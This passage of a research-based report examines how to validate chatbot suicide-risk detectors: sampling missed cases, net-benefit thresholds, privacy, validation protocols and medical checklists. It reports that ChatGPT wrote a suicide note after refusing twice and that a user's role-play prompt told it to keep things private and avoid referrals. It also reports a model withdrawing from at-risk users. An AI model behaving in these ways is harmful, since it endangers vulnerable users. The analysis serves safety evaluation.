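The sensitivity is much less certain. If the software stayed silent, the moderator had to notice the risk unaided while running a group conversation, and only then asked the question. The 1,799 cases in the bottom row therefore include only the missed users whom a moderator noticed. If just 1% of the other 140,666 also involved a user at risk, the software's sensitivity would be about 80% instead of 87.5%. The paper interprets the high negative predictive value, 98.7%, as a sign that "users with SI were not disregarded" (SI means suicidal ideation), but its own count of 1,799 missed cases contradicts this.

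### Reading a random sample of what the software passed

The remedy is to have clinicians read a random sample of unflagged conversations and to weight the results. Suppose the psychologists in the Ash audit had read 1,000 of the 19,200 unflagged sessions and found two users at risk who had received no crisis resources. Each sampled session represents 19.2 sessions, so those two users would imply about 38 missed users among all the unflagged sessions. Adding the three known failures would bring the failure rate to about 7%, assuming that the sample contained no other users at risk and that all 456 unread sessions were true cases.

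That estimate would still be rough. Finding two cases in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.02% to 0.7%, which puts the failure rate between about 1% and 21%. But the margin of error would be known, and the psychologists could narrow it by reading more sessions.

They could also choose the sessions more efficiently by reading a larger share of the doubtful ones. In December, these would include the sessions the judge had flagged in one or two runs out of four. Suppose there were 1,200 doubtful sessions and 18,000 others, and the psychologists read 600 of the doubtful ones and 400 of the others. Each missed user they found among the doubtful sessions would count as 2 in the estimate, and each one they found among the others would count as 45. This works well if nearly all the missed users are in the doubtful group. Otherwise, finding one missed user among the 400 can change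 the estimate a great deal, which is the instability that Cronin and Vickers warned about.

To measure the classifier and the judge together, a company would divide the conversations into four groups: those flagged by both programs, by only the classifier, by only the judge, and by neither. Clinicians would then read a random sample from each group. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes how to extend the Begg–Greenes correction to several tests in this way, using a study with three screening tests. The Ash audit checked only the conversations that the judge alone had flagged.

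### What finding no missed users can prove

If clinicians read a random sample of n conversations and find no missed users, the true rate of missed users may still be above zero. The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on that rate at about 3 ÷ n. If the true rate is r, the chance of finding no missed users in the sample is (1 − r)ⁿ. The limit is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

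If people read 1,000 unflagged Ash sessions and found no missed users, the rate of missed users would probably be below 0.3%. That could still mean up to 58 missed users among the 19,200. The 0.3% limit depends on how many conversations people read, regardless of how many the software processed.

For a general chatbot, checking 1,000 conversations would show almost nothing about how many at-risk users a detector misses. If 0.15% of ChatGPT users are at risk in a given week, a million user-weeks include 1,500 of them. A limit of 0.3% allows for about 3,000 missed users per million, twice as many as are at risk. A random sample of 1,000 user-weeks would contain only one or two users at risk on average, and might well contain none, so even a detector that never flagged anyone could pass.

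To show that the detector misses fewer than 10% of the 1,500, reviewers would have to establish a miss rate below 150 per million, or 0.015%. They would need to read 20,000 unflagged user-weeks and find no missed users. At five minutes each, this would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year for one full-time reviewer. A large company could easily afford that, and it is a small fraction of the work of reviewing every flag.

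In practice the company would need a larger sample. If a detector missed only 5% of users at risk, the 20,000 user-weeks would still have about a 78% chance of including at least one miss, so the detector would usually fail the test despite being good enough. If reviewers wrongly saw a risk in 1% of the user-weeks, they would also report 200 missed users who were not at risk, so other clinicians would have to check every apparent miss.

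### Privacy

Reviewing random conversations is harder to justify to users than reviewing flagged ones. When software detects a possible danger, the company has a reason to let someone read the conversation. Nearly all the people in a random sample would be in no danger, and many would have written about their health, work or relationships believing that nobody would read it.

The studies of real conversations protected privacy in several ways. Ash's users had opted in, the researchers removed identifying details, and an ethics board at New York University approved the study. The transcripts remain unpublished. In Lebanon, software at the helpline transcribed the calls and removed names and other identifying details. The recordings never left the helpline, and the researchers received only the redacted text. A chatbot company could similarly let outside clinicians read redacted conversations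 on its own computers and publish only the counts.

Asking for consent can make the results less reliable, because people who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who refuse. Someone hiding a suicide plan might be especially likely to refuse. The German crisis service avoided much of this problem by obtaining consent through its terms of service, but many users may not have read them. If users are anonymous and a reviewer later finds that the service missed someone at risk, the service cannot contact that person.

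A company that relies on volunteers could at least run its classifier on everyone's conversations, without anyone reading them, and compare the flag rates for volunteers and other users. A large difference would suggest that the volunteers are unrepresentative. Similar rates would be reassuring, but they would not prove that the classifier misses the same share of at-risk users in both groups.

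## How should missed users be weighed against false alarms?

Even if a company knew exactly how many at-risk users its software missed and how many users it flagged by mistake, it would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept to catch one more user at risk. The right number depends on what the company does after an alarm. Showing a helpline number to a user who doesn't need it takes a few seconds of their time, whereas a mistaken visit from the police could be frightening and humiliating.

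### When is it worth acting?

Let p be the probability that a particular user is at risk. If the company acts and the user is not at risk, the action does some needless harm, C_FP. If the company does nothing and the user is at risk, it misses a chance to help, at a cost of C_FN. The expected cost of acting is therefore (1 − p) × C_FP, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_FN. Acting is better when doing nothing would cost more, which means

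p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

Statisticians call the right-hand side the threshold probability. It depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If a missed chance is four times as bad as a needless action, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%.

Few people could say offhand how many times worse a missed user is than a false alarm, but the ratio can be calculated from the lowest risk at which they would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) describes a man who would have a biopsy for prostate cancer only if his risk were 20% or more. In effect, he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find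 one dangerous cancer, which implies a threshold of 10%. A chatbot company could ask clinicians and users how many families they would alert, at most, to reach one whose relative is at risk. An answer of five would imply a threshold of 20%.

C_FN is only the good that the action would have done, so equating it with the harm of a suicide sets it too high. Vickers and his co-authors illustrate this with a drug that has a 1% risk of a side effect as serious as a heart attack. If the drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, it is worth taking only for people whose risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. If it prevents a fifth of them, the threshold drops to 5%. Similarly, if alerting a relative turned out to help half as much as a company had assumed, a threshold of 20% would rise to 33%. If it didn't help at all, no probability would justify it.

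The rule also requires a real probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. Suppose engineers build a classifier on messages of which half express a crisis, and it gives a new message a score of 90%. That score is correct if half of all messages express a crisis, but at a base rate of 0.15%, the same evidence means a probability of about 1.3%. A company that read the score as a probability would alert relatives far too often. The area under the curve would not reveal the mistake, because it depends only on how the classifier ranks people.

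### Net benefit

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin turned the threshold into a way of scoring tests in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). If a test is used on n people and pt is the threshold probability, then

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × pt ÷ (1 − pt).

The last fraction equals C_FP ÷ C_FN. Multiplying the number of false alarms by it gives the number of correct alarms they cancel out. A net benefit of 7 per 100 people is as good as finding 7 people at risk per 100 with no false alarms. A useful test has to score higher than both doing nothing, which always scores zero, and acting on everybody.

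The table applies this to a million user-weeks, 1,500 of which involve a user at risk. It assumes that Verily's filter and OpenAI's moderation model are as accurate as they were on Verily's messages. As illustrative thresholds, 0.1% might suit showing a banner, and 20% might suit sending a message to a relative.

| Strategy | True flags | False flags | Net benefit at 0.1% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
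| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act on everyone | 1,500 | 998,500 | 500 | −248,125 |
| Verily's filter | 1,485 | 7,988 | 1,477 | −512 |
| Verily's filter, then human review | 1,411 | 399 | 1,411 | 1,311 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 628 | 998 | 627 | 379 |

For a banner, the 7,988 false flags cancel out only 8 correct ones, so the filter does much better than showing the banner to nobody or to everybody. For a message to a relative, the same false flags cancel out 1,997 correct ones, and the company would do less harm by switching the filter off. A test beats doing nothing exactly when its PPV is above the threshold, and the filter's PPV of 16% is above the threshold for a banner but below the threshold for a message to a relative.

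Human review makes the filter worth using at the 20% threshold by cutting the false flags to about 400. This assumes that reviewers judge 95% of flagged conversations correctly and that the filter is as specific as it was on Verily's messages. With the accuracy it had on NVIDIA's messages, about 7,000 false flags would remain after review, and the net benefit would be about −360. Review also makes the banner slightly worse, because reviewers discard 74 correct flags while removing false ones that do little harm.

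The best detector also depends on the action. OpenAI's moderation model misses too many users at risk to be a good way to decide who sees a helpline number. But without human review, it is better than Verily's filter for any action with a threshold above about 11%, because it raises few false alarms. A company that uses one classifier at one setting for every kind of response is probably using the wrong setting for some.

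The table leaves out the harm of the review itself, in which strangers read 9,473 private conversations, most of them from people who are not at risk. Vickers and Elkin's method can include this as "test harm". To estimate it, the company would decide the maximum number of conversations it would let people read to find one user at risk, assuming the reviewers never made a mistake. If that maximum is 100, the harm cancels the benefit of 95 correct flags, and the net benefit at the 20% threshold falls from 1,311 to 1,216. If it is 5, the harm is equivalent to 1,895 correct flags, which is more than the original net benefit. The review is worth doing only if the maximum is above about seven.

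### Asking the user

Asking the user directly is the least intrusive response to a possible sign of danger, because nobody else is told and the user can decline to answer. Doctors have long worried that the question itself does harm. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey of 170 German family doctors in which 23% would not assess suicide risk in elderly depressed patients, for fear of encouraging suicidal thoughts. In a survey of 103 English general practitioners, a third believed that such questions could prompt thoughts of self-harm.

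The evidence is against the idea that asking people about suicide harms them. Dazzi and colleagues found 13 papers on this question, published between 2001 and 2013, and none reported a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts after people were asked. In a randomised trial in high schools, researchers asked 1,172 students about suicide and did not ask 1,170 others. Two days later, those who had been asked had lower distress scores than the others.

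Dazzi and colleagues go further and suggest, on weaker evidence, that talking about suicide may reduce suicidal thoughts. Several of the studies tested telephone counselling or a school programme, so any improvement may have come from that help rather than from being asked about suicide. Another study followed adolescents who had been psychiatric inpatients and found that those who were most suicidal at the start improved most. That would happen without any treatment, because people who enter a study at their worst tend to get better.

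Later reviews support the conclusion that asking is safe on average. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues combined eight studies that compared people who had been asked with people who had not, and found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress. They still want more randomised trials with a low risk of bias before they consider the question settled. According to The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research, a meta-analysis by Blades and colleagues found that taking part in suicide research was often beneficial, and about twice as beneficial for adolescents as for adults.

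A chatbot might ask the same user about suicidal thoughts many times, so the effect of repetition matters too. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* reports that repeated surveys over four weeks did not make patients' suicidal thoughts worse on average, though a few patients gave negative feedback. *Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, a published reply to Dazzi and colleagues, objects that nobody can rule out that a given participant will die by suicide after being asked. That is true, but nobody can rule it out for a person who wasn't asked either, so it isn't a reason to avoid asking.

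These studies used questionnaires, interviews and telephone calls, and a badly worded question from a chatbot could still upset someone. Even so, C_FP for a question looks very small, and asking also produces new evidence, which no other response does. In *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, software that judged people's need for help from their written answers became significantly more accurate when one of the prompts asked explicitly about suicide. Part of the gain came from the study's design, because the therapists who supplied the reference standard rated suicidality just before they rated the need for help. But the idea that asking draws out new evidence fits the ASQ researchers' observation in emergency departments that people seldom raise the subject themselves.

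It is therefore odd that chatbots so often skip this step, as they did in the VERA-MH conversations.

### When the chatbot pulls back

A banner bothers the user little more than a question does. Its main harm probably builds up over time, as a novelist who sees one every evening learns to ignore it. A company can measure this by checking whether people who have seen many banners still open them.

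A change in the chatbot's own behaviour is harder for users to ignore, because they came for the conversation. Its replies may become stiff or steer every topic back to professional help. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, tested this with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They asked 43 American therapists and trainees to play fictional clients. Each client sent seven messages, each disclosing one known risk factor, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or a diagnosis of depression. After every reply, the participant recorded whether it acknowledged the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, named a specific resource and invited the client to say more.

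Across 829 replies, OLMo nearly always showed empathy and recommended support of some kind. It named a specific resource in 41% of replies and invited the client to continue in only 14%. Invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When the client mentioned past self-harm in the seventh message, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%, about a sixth of the chance if the client had mentioned it in the first.

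The therapists recorded that OLMo acknowledged risk more often as the disclosures accumulated, but invited less conversation. Judd and colleagues describe this as withdrawal, and they worry that a person who has just confided in a chatbot will take it as rejection. They cite research in which people who used chatbots for emotional support said their main reasons were privacy and freedom from stigma.

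The study can't show that the disclosures caused the withdrawal. Each message added one risk factor, so OLMo may simply issue fewer invitations as any conversation gets longer. A seven-message conversation without risk factors, for example about moving house, would have helped separate the two explanations. Only one therapist rated each reply, and the clients disclosed their risk factors in only five different orders. OLMo was roughly comparable to GPT-4o mini, so current chatbots may behave quite differently. Judd and colleagues also measured what the model wrote, not how real users felt about it.

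Still, the finding exposes a problem with treating false alarms as the only source of harm. All the fictional clients had risk factors, so a flag on any of them would have been reasonable. If a chatbot responds to a correct flag by closing the conversation, the user at risk is worse off than if the software had not flagged them. C_FN is then negative, and a more sensitive detector does more harm. A company has to check that its response helps users at risk before it considers how many other users the response may bother.

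### Telling someone else

When a relative or friend receives an alert, the user loses control of the information. OpenAI's Trusted Contact alerts leave out the transcript, but even the general reason reveals something the user may have told nobody. OpenAI acknowledges that a notice "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing". If a short story triggered the notice, some contacts might laugh it off, but one who already doubts the user's fitness as a parent might take it seriously.

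Adults have to turn on Trusted Contact themselves, so its users have accepted at least some risk of a mistaken message, which lowers C_FP for them. The feature grew out of an earlier one that alerts parents to signs of acute distress on a teenager's linked account. In that case, it is usually the parent who asked for the alerts, while the teenager's privacy is at stake.

In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins public health school, pointed to other weaknesses in OpenAI's feature for nominating a contact. She said that users can open another account, and that it may cause stress if the contact doesn't accept the invitation. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but didn't say how many people had turned the feature on.

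The harm to trust may be larger than the harm to any one user, but net benefit leaves it out because the formula assumes that the notices don't change what users write. Suppose one in ten at-risk users stopped mentioning suicide because they knew ChatGPT might alert a relative. In the table's example, the filter and reviewers would correctly alert the contacts of 1,270 users instead of 1,411, and the net benefit would fall from 1,311 to about 1,170. The notices would still look worthwhile by this measure. But the 150 users who stopped mentioning suicide would also get no question and no helpline number, and in the company's figures suicidal planning would simply appear to have become less common.

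Calling the police is the most intrusive response and the hardest to take back. None of the chatbot studies described so far measured what an unwanted police visit does to people, so any ratio of harm to benefit is a guess. If a needless visit does as much harm as a justified one does good, the threshold is 50%. The filter alone would then have a net benefit of about −6,500 per million user-weeks. Adding reviewers who dismiss 95% of the false alarms would raise it to about 1,000, but if they dismissed only 80%, it would be about −190. If a justified visit did only a quarter as much good, the threshold would be 80%, and even the reviewers who dismiss 95% would fall just short of it, with a PPV of 78%.

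So the case for calling the police based on a transcript is weak unless the reviewers are very good or the conversation contains much stronger evidence than the average flagged one. Wilcox would prefer to have a trained person join the conversation and ask the user what is going on. That would take more staff than sending a notice, but it would expose the user to fewer people, and the user's answers would provide new evidence.

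### What a missed chance can look like

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of ChatGPT conversations on her laptop. Rottenberg had mostly used ChatGPT for tasks such as recipes and job applications, but she had also used a prompt from Reddit to make it act as a therapist called Harry. According to WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple with how to ensure no one else's final conversation is with a machine*, the prompt included instructions to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals.

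*What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025), by Laura Reiley in The New York Times, describes her daughter's conversations with ChatGPT. When her daughter wrote that she had suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT advised her to see a therapist, suggested a safety plan and gave her the number of the 988 crisis line. In early November she told ChatGPT that she was planning to kill herself after Thanksgiving, and it urged her to reach out to someone at once. She also told it that she was hiding her suicidal thoughts from her therapist and did not plan to tell anyone.

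This was a true positive by the definitions used for screening tests, because the model detected the danger. A banner with a helpline number would have repeated advice Rottenberg already had, but the model could have done more in response. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the conversations for NPR, said that the chatbot responded to Rottenberg's requests and not necessarily to her state of mind. A therapist would have asked first about the suicidal thoughts, what had set them off that day, and why she didn't want to tell anyone. ChatGPT also refused twice to write a suicide note for her, then wrote one when she asked a third time.

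Reiley believes her daughter might be alive if she had not had the chatbot to confide in, because the people around her would have learned more about her distress. Nobody can know this. Rottenberg told her parents in December that she was suicidal, although she presented it as something that would pass, and they had already helped her find a therapist and doctors. Reiley writes that even a hospital stay might not have saved her.

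Reiley asks whether the chatbot should have reported the danger to someone who could intervene, as many therapists' ethical codes would require. But she suggests that her daughter may have kept her darkest thoughts from her therapist for fear of being committed. If ChatGPT had been known to make reports, her daughter might have kept those thoughts from it as well. One case can't settle which effect would be larger across millions of users. In this case, though, about three months passed between an explicit statement of intent and the death, which was enough time for a slower and gentler response than an emergency call.

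### Does finding people at risk help them?

The calculations so far assume that acting on a correct flag does some good. The best-known hospital test of this assumption is the ED-SAFE study, described in *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population* (Miller, Camargo and colleagues, 2017). The researchers enrolled 1,376 adults in eight American emergency departments who had attempted suicide or had active suicidal thoughts within the past week, and followed them for a year through interviews and medical records.

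Each department went through three phases. Staff first treated patients as usual, then began screening every patient for suicide risk, and finally added help for those at risk. This help included a second assessment by a physician, a written safety plan and up to seven telephone calls over the following year. Trained advisers made the calls and could also speak to a relative or friend the patient had chosen.

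| Phase | Patients | Attempted suicide within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 497 | 23% |
| Screening alone | 377 | 22% |
| Screening and follow-up | 502 | 18% |

Screening alone made no significant difference. With follow-up, the share who attempted suicide was 5 percentage points lower than under usual care, and the total number of attempts was 30% lower. *Effectiveness of brief psychological interventions for suicidal presentations* puts the number needed to treat at 22, meaning 22 patients had to receive the programme for one to avoid an attempt.

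The telephone calls probably account for most of the effect, because the hospitals delivered the other parts badly. Only 17 patients had a record of the standard second assessment, and 37% of the patients who took the first call remembered getting a written safety plan. By contrast, 61% of the patients in the last phase completed at least one call, and the median among them was six calls.

Miller and colleagues did not randomise patients in ED-SAFE, so something else that changed between the phases could have lowered the number of attempts. They adjusted for differences between the groups and for the time of year, but the confidence interval for the reduction in total attempts only just reaches "no effect". The comparison of screening alone with usual care is also limited, because in every phase the researchers found participants by looking in medical records for signs of self-harm or suicidal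 thoughts. Under usual care, they could therefore enrol only people whose risk staff had already noted. Screening did help departments identify more patients at risk, as SPRC's *Preventing Suicide in the Emergency Department* points out, but the comparison provides little evidence about what happened to people whom staff would otherwise have missed.

The comparison is not encouraging for chatbots, because a banner is closer to screening alone than to a year of calls from psychologists. A banner gives the user a number to ring, which is more than a note in a hospital file does, but the user has to make the call. Even in hospitals, the full programme was resource-intensive and difficult to sustain without research support, according to *Comparing the Acceptability and Quality of Intervention Modalities for Suicidality*.

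In *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023), the US Preventive Services Task Force found the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against screening adults for suicide risk. The reviewers found no suicide risk screening tool that had been tested in more than one study, and only one study that compared the health of screened and unscreened people. They also had too little evidence to judge the harms of screening.

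The statement covers adults with no recognisable signs of suicide risk, so it is relevant to a chatbot that asks every user about suicide. It has little bearing on a chatbot responding to a user who has just described a plan, because a doctor would respond to that person without waiting for a trial.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues estimated the costs of both missed patients and false alarms. They simulated American primary care patients whose doctors use software to predict suicide attempts and offer help to those at high risk. The help was either follow-up contacts, which cost $96 a year and cut the risk of an attempt by 17%, or cognitive behavioural therapy, which cost $1,088 and cut it by 53%. They counted the software as cost-effective if it gained a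 year of healthy life for $150,000 or less.

To justify the follow-up contacts, software with a specificity of 95% had to catch only 17% of future suicide attempts (95% confidence interval 7% to 37%). To justify the therapy, it had to catch 36% (23% to 60%). At those sensitivities, the PPVs for an attempt were 0.8% and 1.7%. By the decision rule, a threshold of 0.8% means treating a missed chance to follow someone up as about 124 times as bad as a needless follow-up. Ross and colleagues conclude that several existing models are accurate enough to try out. Their analysis is a good answer to critics who had argued, based on the review by Belsher and colleagues, that a PPV of 1% makes a test useless.

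Ross and colleagues' PPV of 0.8% can't be applied directly to chatbots, because it is for suicide attempts, whereas the 16% PPV of Verily's filter is for messages that express a crisis. Leaving aside attempts by wrongly flagged users, the filter would reach 0.8% if about one in twenty of the users it correctly flagged attempted suicide within a year. That is conceivable, since nearly a quarter of the ED-SAFE patients did so under usual care, though those patients were probably in much greater danger than the average user who writes about suicide. With the filter's accuracy on NVIDIA's messages, 77% of correctly flagged users would have to attempt suicide within a year, which is not believable.

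The simulation also assumes that everyone the software flagged was assessed in person, at $76 each, and that nearly everyone offered follow-up accepted it. At that price, assessing the 7.6 million weekly flags that Verily's filter might produce on ChatGPT would cost about $580 million a week. A chatbot company that offers only a telephone number spends almost nothing, but it can't assume the same reduction in attempts. The simulation's inputs cover money and patients' time, but not lost privacy or trust. A false alarm therefore costs about $92 for the assessment, including the patient's time, plus the price of any unneeded treatment.

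### Who should set the ratio?

Any company that acts on flags has already chosen, explicitly or implicitly, how many false alarms it will accept to avoid missing one user at risk. People disagree about whose judgement that number should reflect.

One view is that users should decide how to weigh missed cases against false alarms. In medicine, the threshold is supposed to follow the patient's preferences. Vickers and colleagues contrast a patient with young children, who wants to catch any dangerous cancer early, with one who dislikes invasive procedures and would accept a biopsy only if the risk of cancer were higher. Trusted Contact applies the same idea by letting users decide whether anyone may be told, and who. Arthur Evans, head of the American Psychological Association, praised it for letting people name someone in advance "while preserving their choice and autonomy". A choice made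 when someone is well may also reflect what they want better than one made in a crisis. The company could also let users choose how strong the evidence must be before it contacts anyone.

Opponents argue that the people in most danger are the least likely to opt in. Sophie Rottenberg, who asked for privacy in her prompt, would probably not have nominated a contact. Wilcox objects that an optional feature puts the responsibility back on the user. Vaile Wright, also of the American Psychological Association, wants regulation so that companies find errors before release, not after. Reiley suggests that a chatbot might require a suicidal user to complete a safety plan before it gives any further advice. Another reason for outside rules is that the pressures on companies have little to do with what is best for the user. Lawsuits over deaths push them towards more alarms, and the wish to keep users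 talking pushes them towards fewer.

How much this disagreement matters depends on the action. Vickers and colleagues advise recommending a test if it has the highest net benefit across the range of reasonable preferences. At its accuracy on Verily's messages, Verily's filter has a higher net benefit than either doing nothing or acting on everyone at any threshold from about 0.0015% to 16%. People who think a missed chance to help is 10 times as bad as a needless banner should therefore agree with people who think it is 10,000 times as bad that the filter should be used to show banners. The same goes for asking a direct question, which does even less harm when it isn't needed.

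Notifying a relative is different, because reasonable people could set the minimum PPV at 5% or at 50%, and the filter alone meets only the lower threshold. Careful human review would bring more people into agreement, since a PPV of 78% meets both. But a company can't claim that agreement until it has measured how accurately its reviewers judge flagged conversations. Until then, there is a stronger case for letting users decide about notices than for imposing them.

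## What would a sound validation study look like, and does anyone require one?

A company needs trustworthy counts of missed users and false alarms before it can weigh one against the other. None of the chatbot tests described so far provides these counts for the users of a consumer product. An ordinary diagnostic accuracy study, like the 100 that Negeri and colleagues pooled for the PHQ-9, would provide them if it were adapted to a rare condition and to software that keeps changing.

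### A model protocol

Researchers should begin by writing down exactly what they will measure. Suppose the target condition is suicidal thoughts with at least some intent to act, the top two levels of the C-SSRS, at any time during a given week. The unit is the user-week, and the action is showing a helpline banner. The index test is one named version of the classifier, running inside the app with the same system prompt users get. Small changes in the setup can alter the results, and Zuromski and colleagues note that benchmark scores vary substantially with choices such as prompt wording.

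The researchers also fix the threshold in advance and register it publicly with the rest of the plan. Engineers may try any number of thresholds on older data, but the choice must not depend on the study's own data.

Next, the researchers draw users at random from everyone active that week. Each user contributes only one week, so that repeatedly misreading one novelist's fiction doesn't count as several mistakes. The researchers don't exclude anyone for writing fiction, using another language or being hard to classify. If users have to consent, the researchers report how many refused.

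The reference standard is the hardest part. One clinician reads each sampled user-week without seeing the classifier's flag or any banner that followed. If that reader wrongly marked even 1% of safe users as at risk, false cases would outnumber true ones in a sample like this, so two more clinicians independently read everything the first one marks. They also read a random share of the rest to check for cases the first reader missed.

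Reading alone can't reveal what a user left out, so the researchers also invite a random subsample, flagged or not, to a short clinical interview. PHQ-9 studies allowed two weeks between questionnaire and interview. That is too long for suicidal intent, because people can move towards a crisis and back within a single conversation (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026, *AI and Suicide Prevention*). The interview should take place within a day or two and ask about the week in question. The interviewer has to help anyone they find to be in danger, so the researchers save the classifier's output before they contact the user.

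A sound study should publish all four cells of the two-by-two table, with confidence intervals and separate figures for groups such as teenagers and users who disclose their risk indirectly. An overall accuracy figure can't replace the table, for the reasons Meehl and Rosen gave in 1955.

When the company updates the classifier, which only reads conversations, engineers can compare the new version with the old one on the stored conversations in an afternoon. This works less well for the chatbot's own detection, because a new model would have replied differently and the user might then have written something else. The stored conversations also become less representative as users and their slang change, so the company needs a fresh sample from time to time.

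### How many users would it take?

The number of people at risk determines how precisely a study can measure sensitivity. If d is the acceptable margin of error, the number of true cases needed for a 95% confidence interval is roughly

n = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ d².

For an expected sensitivity of 95% and a margin of 3 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.0009, or about 203 cases. OpenAI's 0.15% is the nearest published base rate, although its definition differs somewhat from the one above. At that rate, researchers would need 203 ÷ 0.0015, or about 135,000 randomly sampled user-weeks, to find 203 cases on average. For a 90% chance of finding at least 203, they would need about 148,000.

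If the classifier's specificity were 99.2%, the results might look like this:

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 193 | 1,081 | 1,274 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 134,049 | 134,059 |
| Total | 203 | 135,130 | 135,333 |

The sensitivity is 95%, with a confidence interval from 91% to 97%. The specificity is known far more precisely, to within about 0.05 points, because nearly everyone in the sample is safe. The PPV is 15%, with a confidence interval from 13% to 17%.

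These numbers are too small for most subgroups. If a tenth of the users at risk were teenagers, the study would include only about 20 at-risk teenagers, and a classifier that caught 19 of them could have a true sensitivity anywhere from 76% to 99%. Measuring sensitivity as precisely for teenagers as for all users would take ten times as many user-weeks, unless the researchers sampled teenagers separately.

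Enriched sampling reduces the work by taking more user-weeks from groups where cases are likely. Suppose a million user-weeks include 1,500 at risk, and the classifier flags 10,000, of which 1,425 are at risk. The researchers then run a second, deliberately oversensitive search on the user-weeks the classifier did not flag. It marks another 20,000, which include 70 of the 75 at-risk user-weeks the classifier missed. Clinicians could estimate sensitivity to within about 2.5 percentage points by reading 1,000 of the user-weeks flagged by the classifier and 4,000 of those marked by the second search, then weighting the results. They would read 5,000 user-weeks in total instead of 135,000.

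This margin holds only if the second search missed nobody. Neither program marked the remaining 970,000 or so user-weeks. If clinicians read 5,000 of these and found one missed user, the estimate would include 194 missed users across the whole unmarked group, and the estimated sensitivity would fall from 95% to 84%. To rule out more than 75 further misses, clinicians would have to read about 39,000 of these user-weeks and find none. That would bring the total to about 44,000, still only a third of the random sample.

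Another drawback of enrichment is that a sample built around one classifier's flags is best suited to evaluating that classifier. If the next version flags different users, many of its successes and failures will be among users the first version did not flag. The study sampled only a small fraction of those users, so each sampled case carries a huge weight.

Researchers would need far fewer conversations if they compared 203 known cases from a crisis service with 203 ordinary users. But Lijmer and colleagues found that this two-group design exaggerates accuracy, and researchers could not calculate the PPV directly from the results.

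### Medicine's checklists

Medical researchers have turned most of these precautions into checklists. Reviewers use QUADAS-2 (*Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies-2*), published in 2011, to judge whether an accuracy study is biased. It covers patient selection, the index test, the reference standard, and "flow and timing", meaning who received which test and when. Reviewers check, for example, whether the study enrolled a consecutive or random sample, avoided a case–control design, and specified the threshold in advance. They also judge applicability, meaning whether the patients and the test match those they care about.

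The study of ChatGPT Health's crisis banner by Ramaswamy and colleagues shows how this works. Their main subject was advice on urgency, so the ratings below apply only to their banner results, treated as a measure of how well the banner detects suicidal thoughts:

| Domain | What the study did | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Patient selection | The researchers wrote the scenarios, seven of them about suicidal thoughts | High |
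| Index test | OpenAI had already set the banner's trigger, and the software could not see the researchers' categories | Low |
| Reference standard | The scenario's text established that suicidal thoughts were present | Low for their presence, high for active versus passive |
| Flow and timing | The published banner counts cover 224 of the 1,248 prompts | High |

Applicability is mixed because the study tested the real consumer product, but with artificial prompts. The reference standard gets two ratings because the scenarios clearly described suicidal thoughts, but the researchers' classification of those thoughts as active or passive was open to question.

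QUADAS-2 handles this awkwardly because it gives one rating per study. Its successor, *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026), has reviewers assess each estimate of accuracy separately. Reviewers first describe the ideal accuracy trial for their question, then compare the real studies with it. For a chatbot classifier, that trial would look much like the protocol above. A new "Analysis" domain replaces flow and timing, and it seems the natural place to object that 224 prompts built from seven scenarios are not 224 independent cases.

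Other checklists cover what researchers should report in a paper. Under STARD, the checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies, they should report the intended sample size, whether the people applying the reference standard knew the test result, how missing data were handled, and the full cross-tabulation of results. Its 2025 extension, STARD-AI, adds items about the data and the AI system, including possible bias between groups. TRIPOD-LLM covers studies that develop or evaluate language models in health care, and CHART covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. Both include details that others need to repeat a test, such as the exact model version and the prompts.

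A bad study can satisfy every item on these reporting checklists if the paper describes it honestly. None of the checklists sets a minimum sensitivity. For chatbots, STARD's cross-tabulation would be the most valuable item to adopt, because most of the published tests could not produce the data to fill in all four cells.

### What California requires

No law or guidance described here requires a company to measure or publish the sensitivity, specificity or PPV of its detection system. Two California laws on "companion chatbots" come closest. Both define the term by what a chatbot can do, so they probably cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026).

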